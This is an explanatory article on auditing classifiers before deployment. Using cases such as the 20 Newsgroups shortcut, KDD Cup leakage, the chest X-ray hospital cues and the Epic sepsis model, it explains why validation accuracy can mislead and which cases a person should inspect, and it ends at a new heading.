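# Auditing a classifier before deployment: why validation accuracy can mislead, and which cases a human should inspect

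## Held-out accuracy and the decision to deploy

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Developers usually build one by collecting inputs whose correct labels people already know and adjusting the program until its labels match. Before they deploy it on new inputs, somebody has to decide whether it is good enough. The usual evidence is accuracy, the share of cases that the classifier labels correctly. An audit is a check before deployment for failures that the accuracy does not show.

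Most classifiers output a confidence score between 0 and 1 along with the label, and a threshold turns that score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, an email that scores 0.93 for spam goes to the spam folder. A score of 0.93 does not necessarily mean that the email has a 93% chance of being spam. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, built three sets of scores that were equally good at ranking positive cases above negative ones but differed widely in how well they worked as probabilities.

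Developers have to measure accuracy on cases that are new to the classifier, because a classifier can do well on its training cases just by fitting their peculiarities. *Supervised Classification* (2017), an overview of the field, describes testing on the training cases as a major mistake that practitioners still make. So developers divide their data into a training set for fitting the classifier, a validation set for comparing candidate versions and adjusting settings, and a test set for a final check. The EU's AI Act also separates validation data, used for tuning, from testing data, used for an independent evaluation, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Accuracy on any data kept out of training is called held-out accuracy, or validation accuracy if the data were also used to choose the model.

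### Christianity or atheism?

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give a well-known example of how this evidence can mislead. They trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism by their words. The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 posts to online discussion groups on 20 topics. They then trained a second version on "cleaned" data, after removing by hand many words that would not help classify text from other sources. To test both versions outside the newsgroups, they collected web pages about religion, 819 for each class.

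| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages about religion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by held-out accuracy would have deployed the original classifier, which is much worse than the other on web pages. The two classes of web page are equal in size, so guessing would get 50%, and the original classifier gets only 57%.

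The classifier was relying on words that have nothing to do with atheism. One was "Posting", which occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts are in the atheism class. The word comes from the header, the block of technical lines that news software puts above a message, which includes a line beginning "NNTP-Posting-Host". A feature like this, which predicts the label in the collected data but isn't connected to the task, is called a shortcut. "Posting" can't produce 94% accuracy alone, since nearly four in five posts lack it, but Ribeiro and colleagues also found the classifier using "Host", "Re" and, after they deleted the headers, the names of frequent posters.

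The held-out posts did not expose this because they have the same headers. The blog post *LIME*, which accompanied the paper in April 2016, gives the counts for another classifier on the same two groups. "Posting" appears in 21.6% of the training posts, only two of them Christian, and in almost 20% of the test posts, again only two of them Christian. Using the shortcut therefore raises a classifier's accuracy on both the training and the test posts. Splitting the posts by date, as the standard version of the collection does, does not fix this, because the headers look much the same before and after the date.

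*The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a page in the documentation of the programming library scikit-learn, shows how much such clues can raise a classifier's score. A simple classifier that sorted posts into four of the newsgroups had an F-score of 0.88. The F-score combines the share of a group's posts that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that group that are correct. Removing headers, signatures and quoted passages from the test posts lowered the same classifier's score to 0.77.

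The 94.0% is a fair estimate of accuracy on posts from those newsgroups with their headers included, and the original classifier might well be the better product for sorting an archive of such posts. The headers are also not the only reason accuracy falls on the web pages. The cleaned classifier loses almost 20 points there too, presumably in part because people write web pages differently from posts. Ribeiro and colleagues picked a dataset with known faults, so their result shows that a reversal can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

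Validation accuracy can still mislead with newer models. *PairCLIP-SWA* (2026) describes detectors for deepfakes, images that a computer has generated or altered to pass as real photographs. The versions with the best validation accuracy, about 98.4%, fell to 88.85% on a test set from the same collection. A version made by averaging the model's weights late in training had the lowest validation accuracy but reached 94.76% on the test set. Choosing by validation accuracy would have meant deploying a detector with 2.1 times as many test errors. Nearly all the extra errors were real photographs that the detector classified as fake, perhaps because it treated poor image quality as a sign of fakery.

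Still, held-out accuracy often picks the right candidate even where it overstates how good that candidate is. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reviews a case in which researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Classifiers did 11–14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. The ranking is most likely to change when one candidate depends on a shortcut much more than its rival does, as was the case with the two newsgroup classifiers.

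### How much chance can explain

Any accuracy comes from a finite sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different figure. Could the gap between 94.0% and 57.3% be bad luck? The textbook answer uses a 95% confidence interval. If a classifier is right on a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent cases, the interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

With 94% accuracy on 1,000 cases, the standard error is 0.0075, which gives an interval of about plus or minus 1.5 points, or 92.5% to 95.5%. The margin for the 1,638 web pages is about 2.4 points. The two accuracies differ by 36.7 points, so chance is not a serious explanation.

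The "95%" describes the method: if one drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, ran simulations of this and found that the textbook formula can fall far short of 95% when the sample is small or the accuracy is high. Take 57 correct out of 60. The formula gives a range of 89.5% to 100.5%, and the upper end is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of approximation below a few hundred cases. A better choice is the Wilson interval:

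$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

*Beyond Anatomy* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.3% to 98.3% for the accuracy of a brain-scan classifier that got 57 out of 60 cases right. With 94% accuracy on 1,000 cases, the Wilson formula gives an interval of 92.4% to 95.3%, and the choice of formula hardly matters.

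Both formulas assume that the cases are independent, but newsgroup posts are not. A few people write many of the posts, and if the classifier recognises one person's name, it will get all of that person's posts right. Anglin shows that the interval then has to be wider, because 1,000 texts by 100 authors contain less information than 1,000 texts by 1,000 authors.

More held-out data would not have helped with the larger problem. With 100,000 held-out posts, the margin would shrink to 0.15 points, but it would still apply only to accuracy on newsgroup posts with headers. A confidence interval covers random error in sampling from one population. *Beyond Anatomy* makes a similar point about its own interval, which leaves out the effect of selecting the model and any peculiarities shared by patients from one hospital.

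### Four premises

The step from "94% on held-out data" to "good enough to deploy" is an inference, and it needs premises that people rarely write down. Freiesleben and Zezulka list what is necessary just to treat the score as an estimate of the average error on new cases from the same source: the test cases must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. Claims about usefulness need more. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, count six assumptions between a model's accuracy and its fitness for an application, some of them ethical. For a decision about deployment, most of what matters in the two lists fits into four premises:

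1. The validation cases come from the deployment distribution, that is, the population of inputs and true labels that the classifier will meet in use.
2. The validation cases are independent of training and of the choice of model.
3. The labels and the metric measure what the product is for.
4. The average hides no group of cases that matters.

If all four conditions hold and the sample is large, 94% accuracy on the validation set is a good reason to expect about 94% in use, and to be satisfied with it.

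The newsgroup classifier's validation data don't match deployment, at least if it will be used on web pages. Many safety tools have the same problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which are texts written to make a language model misbehave. On held-out examples from the datasets used for training, one classifier rated a malicious prompt as less suspicious than a harmless one in about 3 of every 1,000 pairs. On datasets left out of training entirely, the figure was 88. Another form of mismatch is leakage, where the training and validation data contain information about the label that will be absent in use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number predicted the diagnosis.

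Validation cases also stop being independent of the classifier when a team uses them to choose it, which is harder to notice. Suppose a team trains 20 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 validation cases. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score nearly 92% on average by luck, and the team will report that score. A fresh test set removes this problem until the team starts using it to choose classifiers too.

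A classifier can have high accuracy and still fail at its purpose. Baygin and colleagues calculate that when 1% of cases are positive, a rule that labels every case negative is 99% accurate but finds none of the positives. Accuracy also counts every mistake the same. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that labelling a person in a photograph as an animal lowers accuracy no more than a harmless mistake would.

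A classifier can average 94% accuracy while getting only 40% of cases right in a group that makes up 5% of the data, if its accuracy on the other 95% is 96.8%. If that group is pedestrians crossing the road, the average gives little assurance that the classifier is safe to deploy.

Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers published at leading language and vision conferences between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, 53 used other data (some papers did both), and only 26 gave any kind of error bar. Few papers broke down results by group. Such evaluations may be acceptable in research that compares learning methods, but they are a weak basis for deploying a particular classifier in a hospital.

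### Looking at cases

Accuracy on the deployment data usually can't be measured before deployment, because those data usually have no labels and may not exist yet. Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs have to assume some link between the validation data and the new data. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents one such method and acknowledges that no guarantee is possible without such an assumption. It recommends manual review or more labelling when the estimate is too low or the mix of classes seems to have changed a lot.

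Manual review also depends on the reviewer finding, in the selected cases, what the accuracy does not show. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing the reviewer a short explanation with each case, in words or as marked parts of an image, of which parts of the input pushed the classifier towards its label. Their method, LIME, takes one post and makes many copies of it with some of the words deleted at random. It runs the classifier on every copy, then fits a simple formula that predicts the score from which of a few words are present, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The explanation lists those words with their weights in the formula. In the blog post's example, a classifier gives a post a score of 0.57 for atheism, and the explanation assigns 0.14 of that to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP". Deleting both words lowers the score to about 0.31. Neither word has anything to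 do with atheism, so a reviewer can see that something is wrong without knowing any machine learning.

Nobody can read 10,000 explanations, though. Ribeiro and colleagues write B for the inspection budget, the number of cases a person has the time and patience to examine, and call choosing those cases the pick step. An auditor who needs a minute per case and has two hours has a budget of 120 cases. The pick step is necessary with or without explanations. An auditor could, for example, choose cases at random, look for typical or odd ones, or, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, use an algorithm that tries to cover the words that matter most to the classifier.

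The second inference also assumes that the B cases include the fault, and that the person notices it and correctly judges how far it extends. The word "posting" is so common that a random pick of six test posts would include at least one containing it about three times in four. But it points to the correct label in nearly all the posts that contain it, so an auditor who looked only at mistakes would seldom see it, and one who saw only the post and its correct label would have no reason to pause over it. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Groce and colleagues in which people examined many of a classifier's mistakes on 20 Newsgroups and did not notice the serious problems in the data.

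## Deployment data that differ from the validation data

Validation data show how a classifier performs on the population they came from. Call that population $P$ and the deployment distribution $Q$. A loss function $\ell$ gives every prediction a penalty, here 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If the classifier $f$ assigns the label $f(x)$ to an input $x$ whose true label is $y$, the gap between use and validation is the difference between its average penalties on the two populations:

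$$\text{gap}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

With these penalties, the gap is the fall in accuracy. For the original newsgroup classifier, accuracy falls by about 37 percentage points between newsgroup posts and web pages. Validation data can estimate only the second term.

$P$ and $Q$ each describe how often every combination of input and label occurs. Such a joint distribution splits in two ways:

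$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

The common names for types of distribution shift depend on which factor changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$, the mix of inputs | $p(y\mid x)$, the right label for a given input | A spam filter built on office email moves to a university |
| Label shift | $p(y)$, how common each label is | $p(x\mid y)$, what the cases with each label look like | Flu becomes more common in winter, with the same symptoms |
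| Concept shift | $p(y\mid x)$, the right label for a given input | Often $p(x)$ | A company decides that newsletters now count as spam |

Real shifts usually mix these three types, but the type determines what a team can correct for. Under pure label shift, a team can measure accuracy separately for each label and recombine the figures in the new proportions. Under pure covariate shift, it can weight each validation case by $q(x)/p(x)$, where $q$ and $p$ are the frequencies of that input in $Q$ and $P$, so that the cases common in use count for more. Weighting fails when deployment brings inputs that never occur in the validation data. For example, if the validation data contain only newsgroup posts, reweighting them cannot measure accuracy on web pages. Concept shift is the worst of the three for an auditor because the inputs may look exactly as before, so only new labels can reveal it.

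### When positives become rare

Take a classifier that finds 90% of the positive cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the negative ones (its specificity). Its precision is the share of its positive labels that are correct. If $\pi$ is the share of cases that are positive, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones. On a validation set where half the cases are positive, its precision is 90%. If only 2% of cases are positive in deployment, then 10,000 cases include 200 positives and 9,800 negatives. The classifier flags 180 of the positives and 980 of the negatives, so its precision falls to 180 out of 1,160, or about 16%.

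A classifier that is right on 90% of each class has an accuracy of 90% whatever the proportions of the classes. Accuracy can even rise while precision falls. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, accuracy rises from 87.5% to 94.7% as positives fall from half the cases to 2%, while precision falls from 94% to 25%. People often build balanced validation sets for rare problems, since a random sample would contain few positives, so it is easy to mistake precision on the validation set for precision in deployment. The figure is easy to correct if somebody knows roughly how common positives will be.

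### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

Accuracy may also fall in use because the validation figure was too high. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet validation images, and many suspected that the classifiers had adapted to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set of 10,000 images in the same way as the old one. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then selected valid images under the original instructions.

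Every classifier did worse. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older classifier, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Let $S$ be the old test set and $S'$ the new one, and write $L$ for the error rate on a sample or a population. The rise in error then has three parts:

$$L_{S'} - L_S = \underbrace{(L_{S'} - L_Q)}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{(L_Q - L_P)}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{(L_P - L_S)}_{\text{over-use of } S}$$

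With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about one point of the drop. To separate the other two explanations, Recht and colleagues compared classifiers of different ages. Newer classifiers lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. Over-use should have made them lose the most, because they had been through more rounds of tuning on the old images. On average, a classifier's new accuracy was 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old images corresponded to a little more than a point on the new ones.

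The remaining explanation is distribution shift, even though the researchers had tried hard to avoid it. They could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images, so small differences in how people had selected the photographs were apparently enough to lower accuracy by 11 points. Smaller drops can matter too. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the best classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, but its error rate nearly tripled.

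This is reassuring about overuse of the validation set, though perhaps less so for a product team than for ImageNet researchers. Chance can inflate the best classifier's score much less on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images than on the 1,000 cases in the earlier example of 20 classifiers.

### The patient ID

Leakage, unlike shift or over-use, is a fault in the collected data themselves. The patient ID that Ribeiro and colleagues mention comes from the KDD Cup 2008, a competition to detect breast cancer from features of X-ray images. *Leakage in Data Mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, gives it as an example of leakage.

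Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, describe how they won it. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. The IDs fell into separate ranges:

| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

In the top range of patient IDs, all 18 patients with cancer were below 4,870,000, and only three healthy patients were. Perlich and colleagues guessed that the data came from several institutions, some of which screened healthy people while others treated sick ones. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more positive cases.

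The effect was large in one of the two tasks, where entrants had to list as many patients as possible who certainly did not have cancer. When Perlich and colleagues ranked the training patients without the IDs, the first cancer patient typically appeared within the top 200, compared with around position 1,100 when they used the IDs. They submitted a list of 1,020 patients and won by a wide margin. The same model would be useless or dangerous for this purpose in a hospital that numbers its patients differently.

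As with the newsgroup headers, the held-out data could not expose the problem, because the IDs were related to cancer in the same way in the competition's test data as in the training data. A team that chooses by validation accuracy will even prefer a classifier that uses the ID to one that doesn't. The same is true of any shortcut whose link to the label is equally strong in both sets.

The images also contained information about their source, so deleting the ID would not have been enough. Perlich and colleagues tried to predict the ID range of each suspicious spot from the 117 image features, using only spots that were not cancer. For the lowest range, they reached an AUC of 0.865. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They concluded that every team's results were probably inflated, including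 those of teams that never looked at the ID.

*Leakage in data mining* (2012), the journal version of the paper by Kaufman and colleagues, recommends preventing leakage by managing data so that learning and predicting are kept separate. In practice, someone has to check whether the classifier will have each piece of information when it makes a prediction, and whether that information will still mean the same thing.

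### Pneumonia and the metal token

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found much the same problem in chest X-rays and measured how it affected performance at other hospitals. They had 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on the first two sources and kept the Indiana X-rays as an external test.

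| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The combined AUC is far higher than the AUC for either hospital alone, and the difference in pneumonia rates can explain why. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays were positive, compared with only 1.2% at NIH. A rule could therefore score well without using any information about the lungs, by giving every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. About 91% of the positives came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the negatives from NIH, so if one positive and one negative are picked at random, this rule ranks the positive higher in 73% of pairs. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and a random ranking is right half the time. This gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on the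 test data.

A network can easily learn to tell which hospital an X-ray came from. One trained to do this was correct for over 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. It detected the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall prevalence of pneumonia at 5%. When the prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the X-rays from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Judged by the internal result alone, the network trained on the unbalanced set would have seemed much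 better. Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays, so its AUCs are imprecise, but they did not show the 0.16 rise seen internally.

The hospitals also differed in how they labelled pneumonia. Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so some of the difference between sites may be concept shift. Performance fell significantly in three of the five comparisons between internal and external data, but networks trained on a single hospital's data did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from that hospital.

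Label shift also has a large effect on precision here. Zech and colleagues set the threshold at each hospital so that the network trained at Mount Sinai found 95% of the pneumonia cases. Its alarms were correct 48% of the time at Mount Sinai and 1.4% of the time at NIH. Specificity was also lower at NIH, but even with Mount Sinai's specificity, precision would have fallen to about 2% because pneumonia was rarer at NIH.

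Testing only on one's own hospital does not remove shortcuts, because images from a single hospital still come from different sources. A network could tell images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its inpatient wards without a single error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

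Some shortcuts remain a problem even when the validation data match the deployment data perfectly. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is visible on the X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier may learn to detect the tube, do well at every hospital, and still miss emergency department patients who have not yet been treated.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that COVID-19 classifiers had high accuracy on X-rays from the sources they were trained on and poor accuracy on X-rays from new sources. They suspect that differences in machines and in how patients were positioned caused the gap. Performance can also drop within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested one COVID-19 classifier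 on two sets of patients from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the set it was developed on, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on another set, which ran until January 2022.

### Equal accuracy, different classifiers

Using the hospital as a cue raised the pneumonia network's internal score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes how a classifier can come to rely on a shortcut even when the shortcut brings no such advantage. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that are equally accurate on held-out data. Some of these may rely on sensible features and others on shortcuts, and a team cannot use validation accuracy to tell them apart. Which one the team gets depends on details such as the random seed, the number that determines the classifier's random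 starting values and the order of its training cases.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary validation images, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, the best and worst copies would differ by about 11 points on the pixelated images. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

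The effect depends heavily on the kind of shift. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation of accuracy across copies was only about 0.2 points. Pairs of copies still disagreed on the label for half of those photographs, compared with 16% of the ordinary ones, so copies with similar accuracy can make quite different mistakes.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten copies of a classifier that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. The copies differed more on images from a type of camera that was absent from training than on the standard test images, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. The evidence was weaker for ten copies of a skin-disease classifier. Accuracy varied more for some skin types than it did overall, but the extra variation looked like more than sampling noise for only one skin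 type, and they call this result exploratory.

A team therefore has to audit the exact classifier it will deploy. If someone retrains it with the same code and data, the earlier inspection may no longer apply, even if the validation accuracy is the same. Some equally accurate classifiers may be much more robust than others, so a team that trains several and tests them on shifted data can sometimes pick a more robust one without losing validation accuracy.

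### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating it early saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, sold a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals used it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic built and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

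*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Those counts imply that about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, compared with 7% of all stays.

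Epic and the University of Michigan team defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The Michigan team used clinical criteria. This is concept shift, as described in the table above, because the same patient record can have one label under the billing definition and another under the clinical one. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection, so the score partly reflected what the staff already knew.

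Results from one hospital can be unrepresentative, and other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs from external studies of this first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Some hospitals could therefore match the validation figure, but a hospital could not tell from that figure whether it would be one of them.

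Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in live use across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. This time the live results were in line with the developer's, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The old version, run silently alongside the new one, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and performed worse at every site.

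So a validation figure can carry over when the developer removes the main differences between validation and use. But even with a good AUC, each hospital still had to determine its own alert threshold and precision. On a scale from 0 to 100, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. At those settings, precision ranged from 13% to 26% across the four systems, so at least 74% of flagged encounters at every site were false alarms. Because sepsis is rare among hospital patients, even a model that ranks them well will produce many false alarms.

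The live figures also somewhat overstate the model's performance. They leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. The model's alerts could also change the outcome it was measured against, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small, but in general a deployed classifier can change its own deployment distribution.

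### Does accuracy still pick the best classifier?

Even when validation accuracy overestimates accuracy in deployment, a team can use it to choose between classifiers if the shift lowers every classifier's accuracy in a regular way, as it often does. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models of many types and tested each one on data from its training distribution and on shifted data. They plotted the two accuracies against each other after applying the probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that going from 50% to 84% covers about the same distance as going from 84% to 98%.

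When each model's accuracy on the original data was plotted against its accuracy on the shifted data, the points lay close to a straight line for many pairs of datasets. A line accounted for over 99% of the variation between models on the rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10, and 98% on satellite images from later years. Changing the size of the model, the length of training or the amount of data moved a model along the line. Accuracy was usually much lower on the shifted data, but the model that was better before the shift was nearly always better after it.

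The newsgroup classifiers are an exception, as their ranking reversed on the web pages. Miller and colleagues found others, including Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the task is to detect tumours and the shifted data come from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one, so validation accuracy would give a hospital almost no help in choosing among them.

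A linear relationship across thousands of models is also less useful for choosing between the last two candidates. Much of the correlation comes from the difference between weak and strong models, but few teams need help choosing between a classifier with 60% accuracy and one with 90%. The final candidates usually have similar accuracy, like the 50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained. On the rebuilt ImageNet, the overall ranking hardly changed, but the classifier that had ranked fourth came first and the one that had ranked first came third.

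Classifiers that are more accurate on validation data can be systematically worse after a shift. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) presents a set of 1,000 correctly labelled images in the style of CIFAR-10 that demonstrates this. Across many standard models, an increase in CIFAR-10 accuracy from 60% to 80% goes with a drop of about 20 percentage points on these images. The researchers assembled the set to produce this reversal, so the result shows that a reversal is possible, not that it is common.

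*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes conditions under which models that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on data that differ from it. In one experiment, the colour of handwritten digits was weakly related to their labels, and some training labels were wrong. With few wrong labels, models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on data where colour was a poorer guide to the label. With many wrong labels, this relation became negative. The same happened with satellite images, but there the relation became positive again when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels. Wrong labels and shortcuts, like the digits' colour, are both common in real datasets.

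*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that these inverse correlations also occur outside artificial experiments, but that their frequency is hard to estimate. It argues that more training data is unlikely to prevent them unless someone selects the data carefully, because a biased collection stays biased as it grows.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a related trade-off in two newer models that handle both images and text, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Extra training on sets with a growing share of examples in which a shortcut misleads raised their accuracy on new kinds of misleading examples and lowered it on ordinary ones. Which version of a model looks better therefore depends on how many misleading examples the test set contains, and a validation set drawn from the usual sources may contain few.

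A team can sometimes check in advance whether the ranking will hold, without any labels from deployment. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often pairs of models give the same answer on familiar data and on shifted data. Where accuracy on the two kinds of data followed a straight line, agreement did too, with almost the same slope and intercept, so a team could estimate the line for accuracy from unlabelled inputs. On Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line, so the lack of a line in agreement can warn a team that the ranking may not hold.

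A more recent comparison of such methods, *ODP-Bench* (2025), finds that they fail on datasets where groups of cases differ because of a strong shortcut. The tested methods ranked performance reasonably well when the researchers instead grouped images by the category of object shown, without a strong shortcut. Unlabelled deployment data are therefore least helpful when validation accuracy is most misleading. In that situation, a team needs either labels from deployment or a person who can recognise the shortcut by looking at the cases.

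## Metrics that do not measure the product's goal

A classifier that is 94% accurate even on labels from deployment may still be the wrong one to deploy, because accuracy may not measure the product's goal. The labels can be a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. The metric can weight errors differently from how the people affected by them would. People can also change their behaviour in response to the classifier's output, which no fixed dataset records.

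### Unequal costs

Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are positive, and a missed positive does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. Classifier A labels every case negative. Classifier B finds 40 of the positives but raises 70 false alarms.

| Classifier | Positives missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 95% | 1,000 |
| B | 10 | 70 | 92% | 270 |

Suppose classifier A makes 50 misses and no false alarms on a validation set, while classifier B makes 10 misses and 70 false alarms. A is more accurate, but if a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, A's mistakes cost almost four times as much as B's. The figure of 20 doesn't have to be exact. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs $c$, A's mistakes cost $50c$ and B's cost $10c + 70$, so B's cost less whenever $c$ is above 1.75.

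Other choices depend more on the exact value of $c$. Suppose a classifier C misses 2 positives but raises 300 false alarms, which makes it 69.8% accurate. It is better than B only if $c$ is above 28.75. A patient who fears an undetected illness might put $c$ at 50, while a nurse who has to check every alarm might put it at 10. They would choose different classifiers, and more data would not settle the disagreement.

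The costs also determine where to set the threshold. If a case has probability $p$ of being positive, leaving it unflagged costs $pc$ on average and flagging it costs $1-p$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

With $c = 20$, the team should flag any case with a probability above 4.8%. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if both kinds of error are equally harmful. The rule works only if the classifier's scores can be read as probabilities.

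Adding up harm in this way assumes that the seventieth false alarm does no more harm than the first. But when most of a model's alerts are wrong, as the sepsis model's were, staff may stop reading them. If they do, they will also miss some of B's 40 correct alarms, and we can't tell from the labelled cases how many.

### Health costs and health needs

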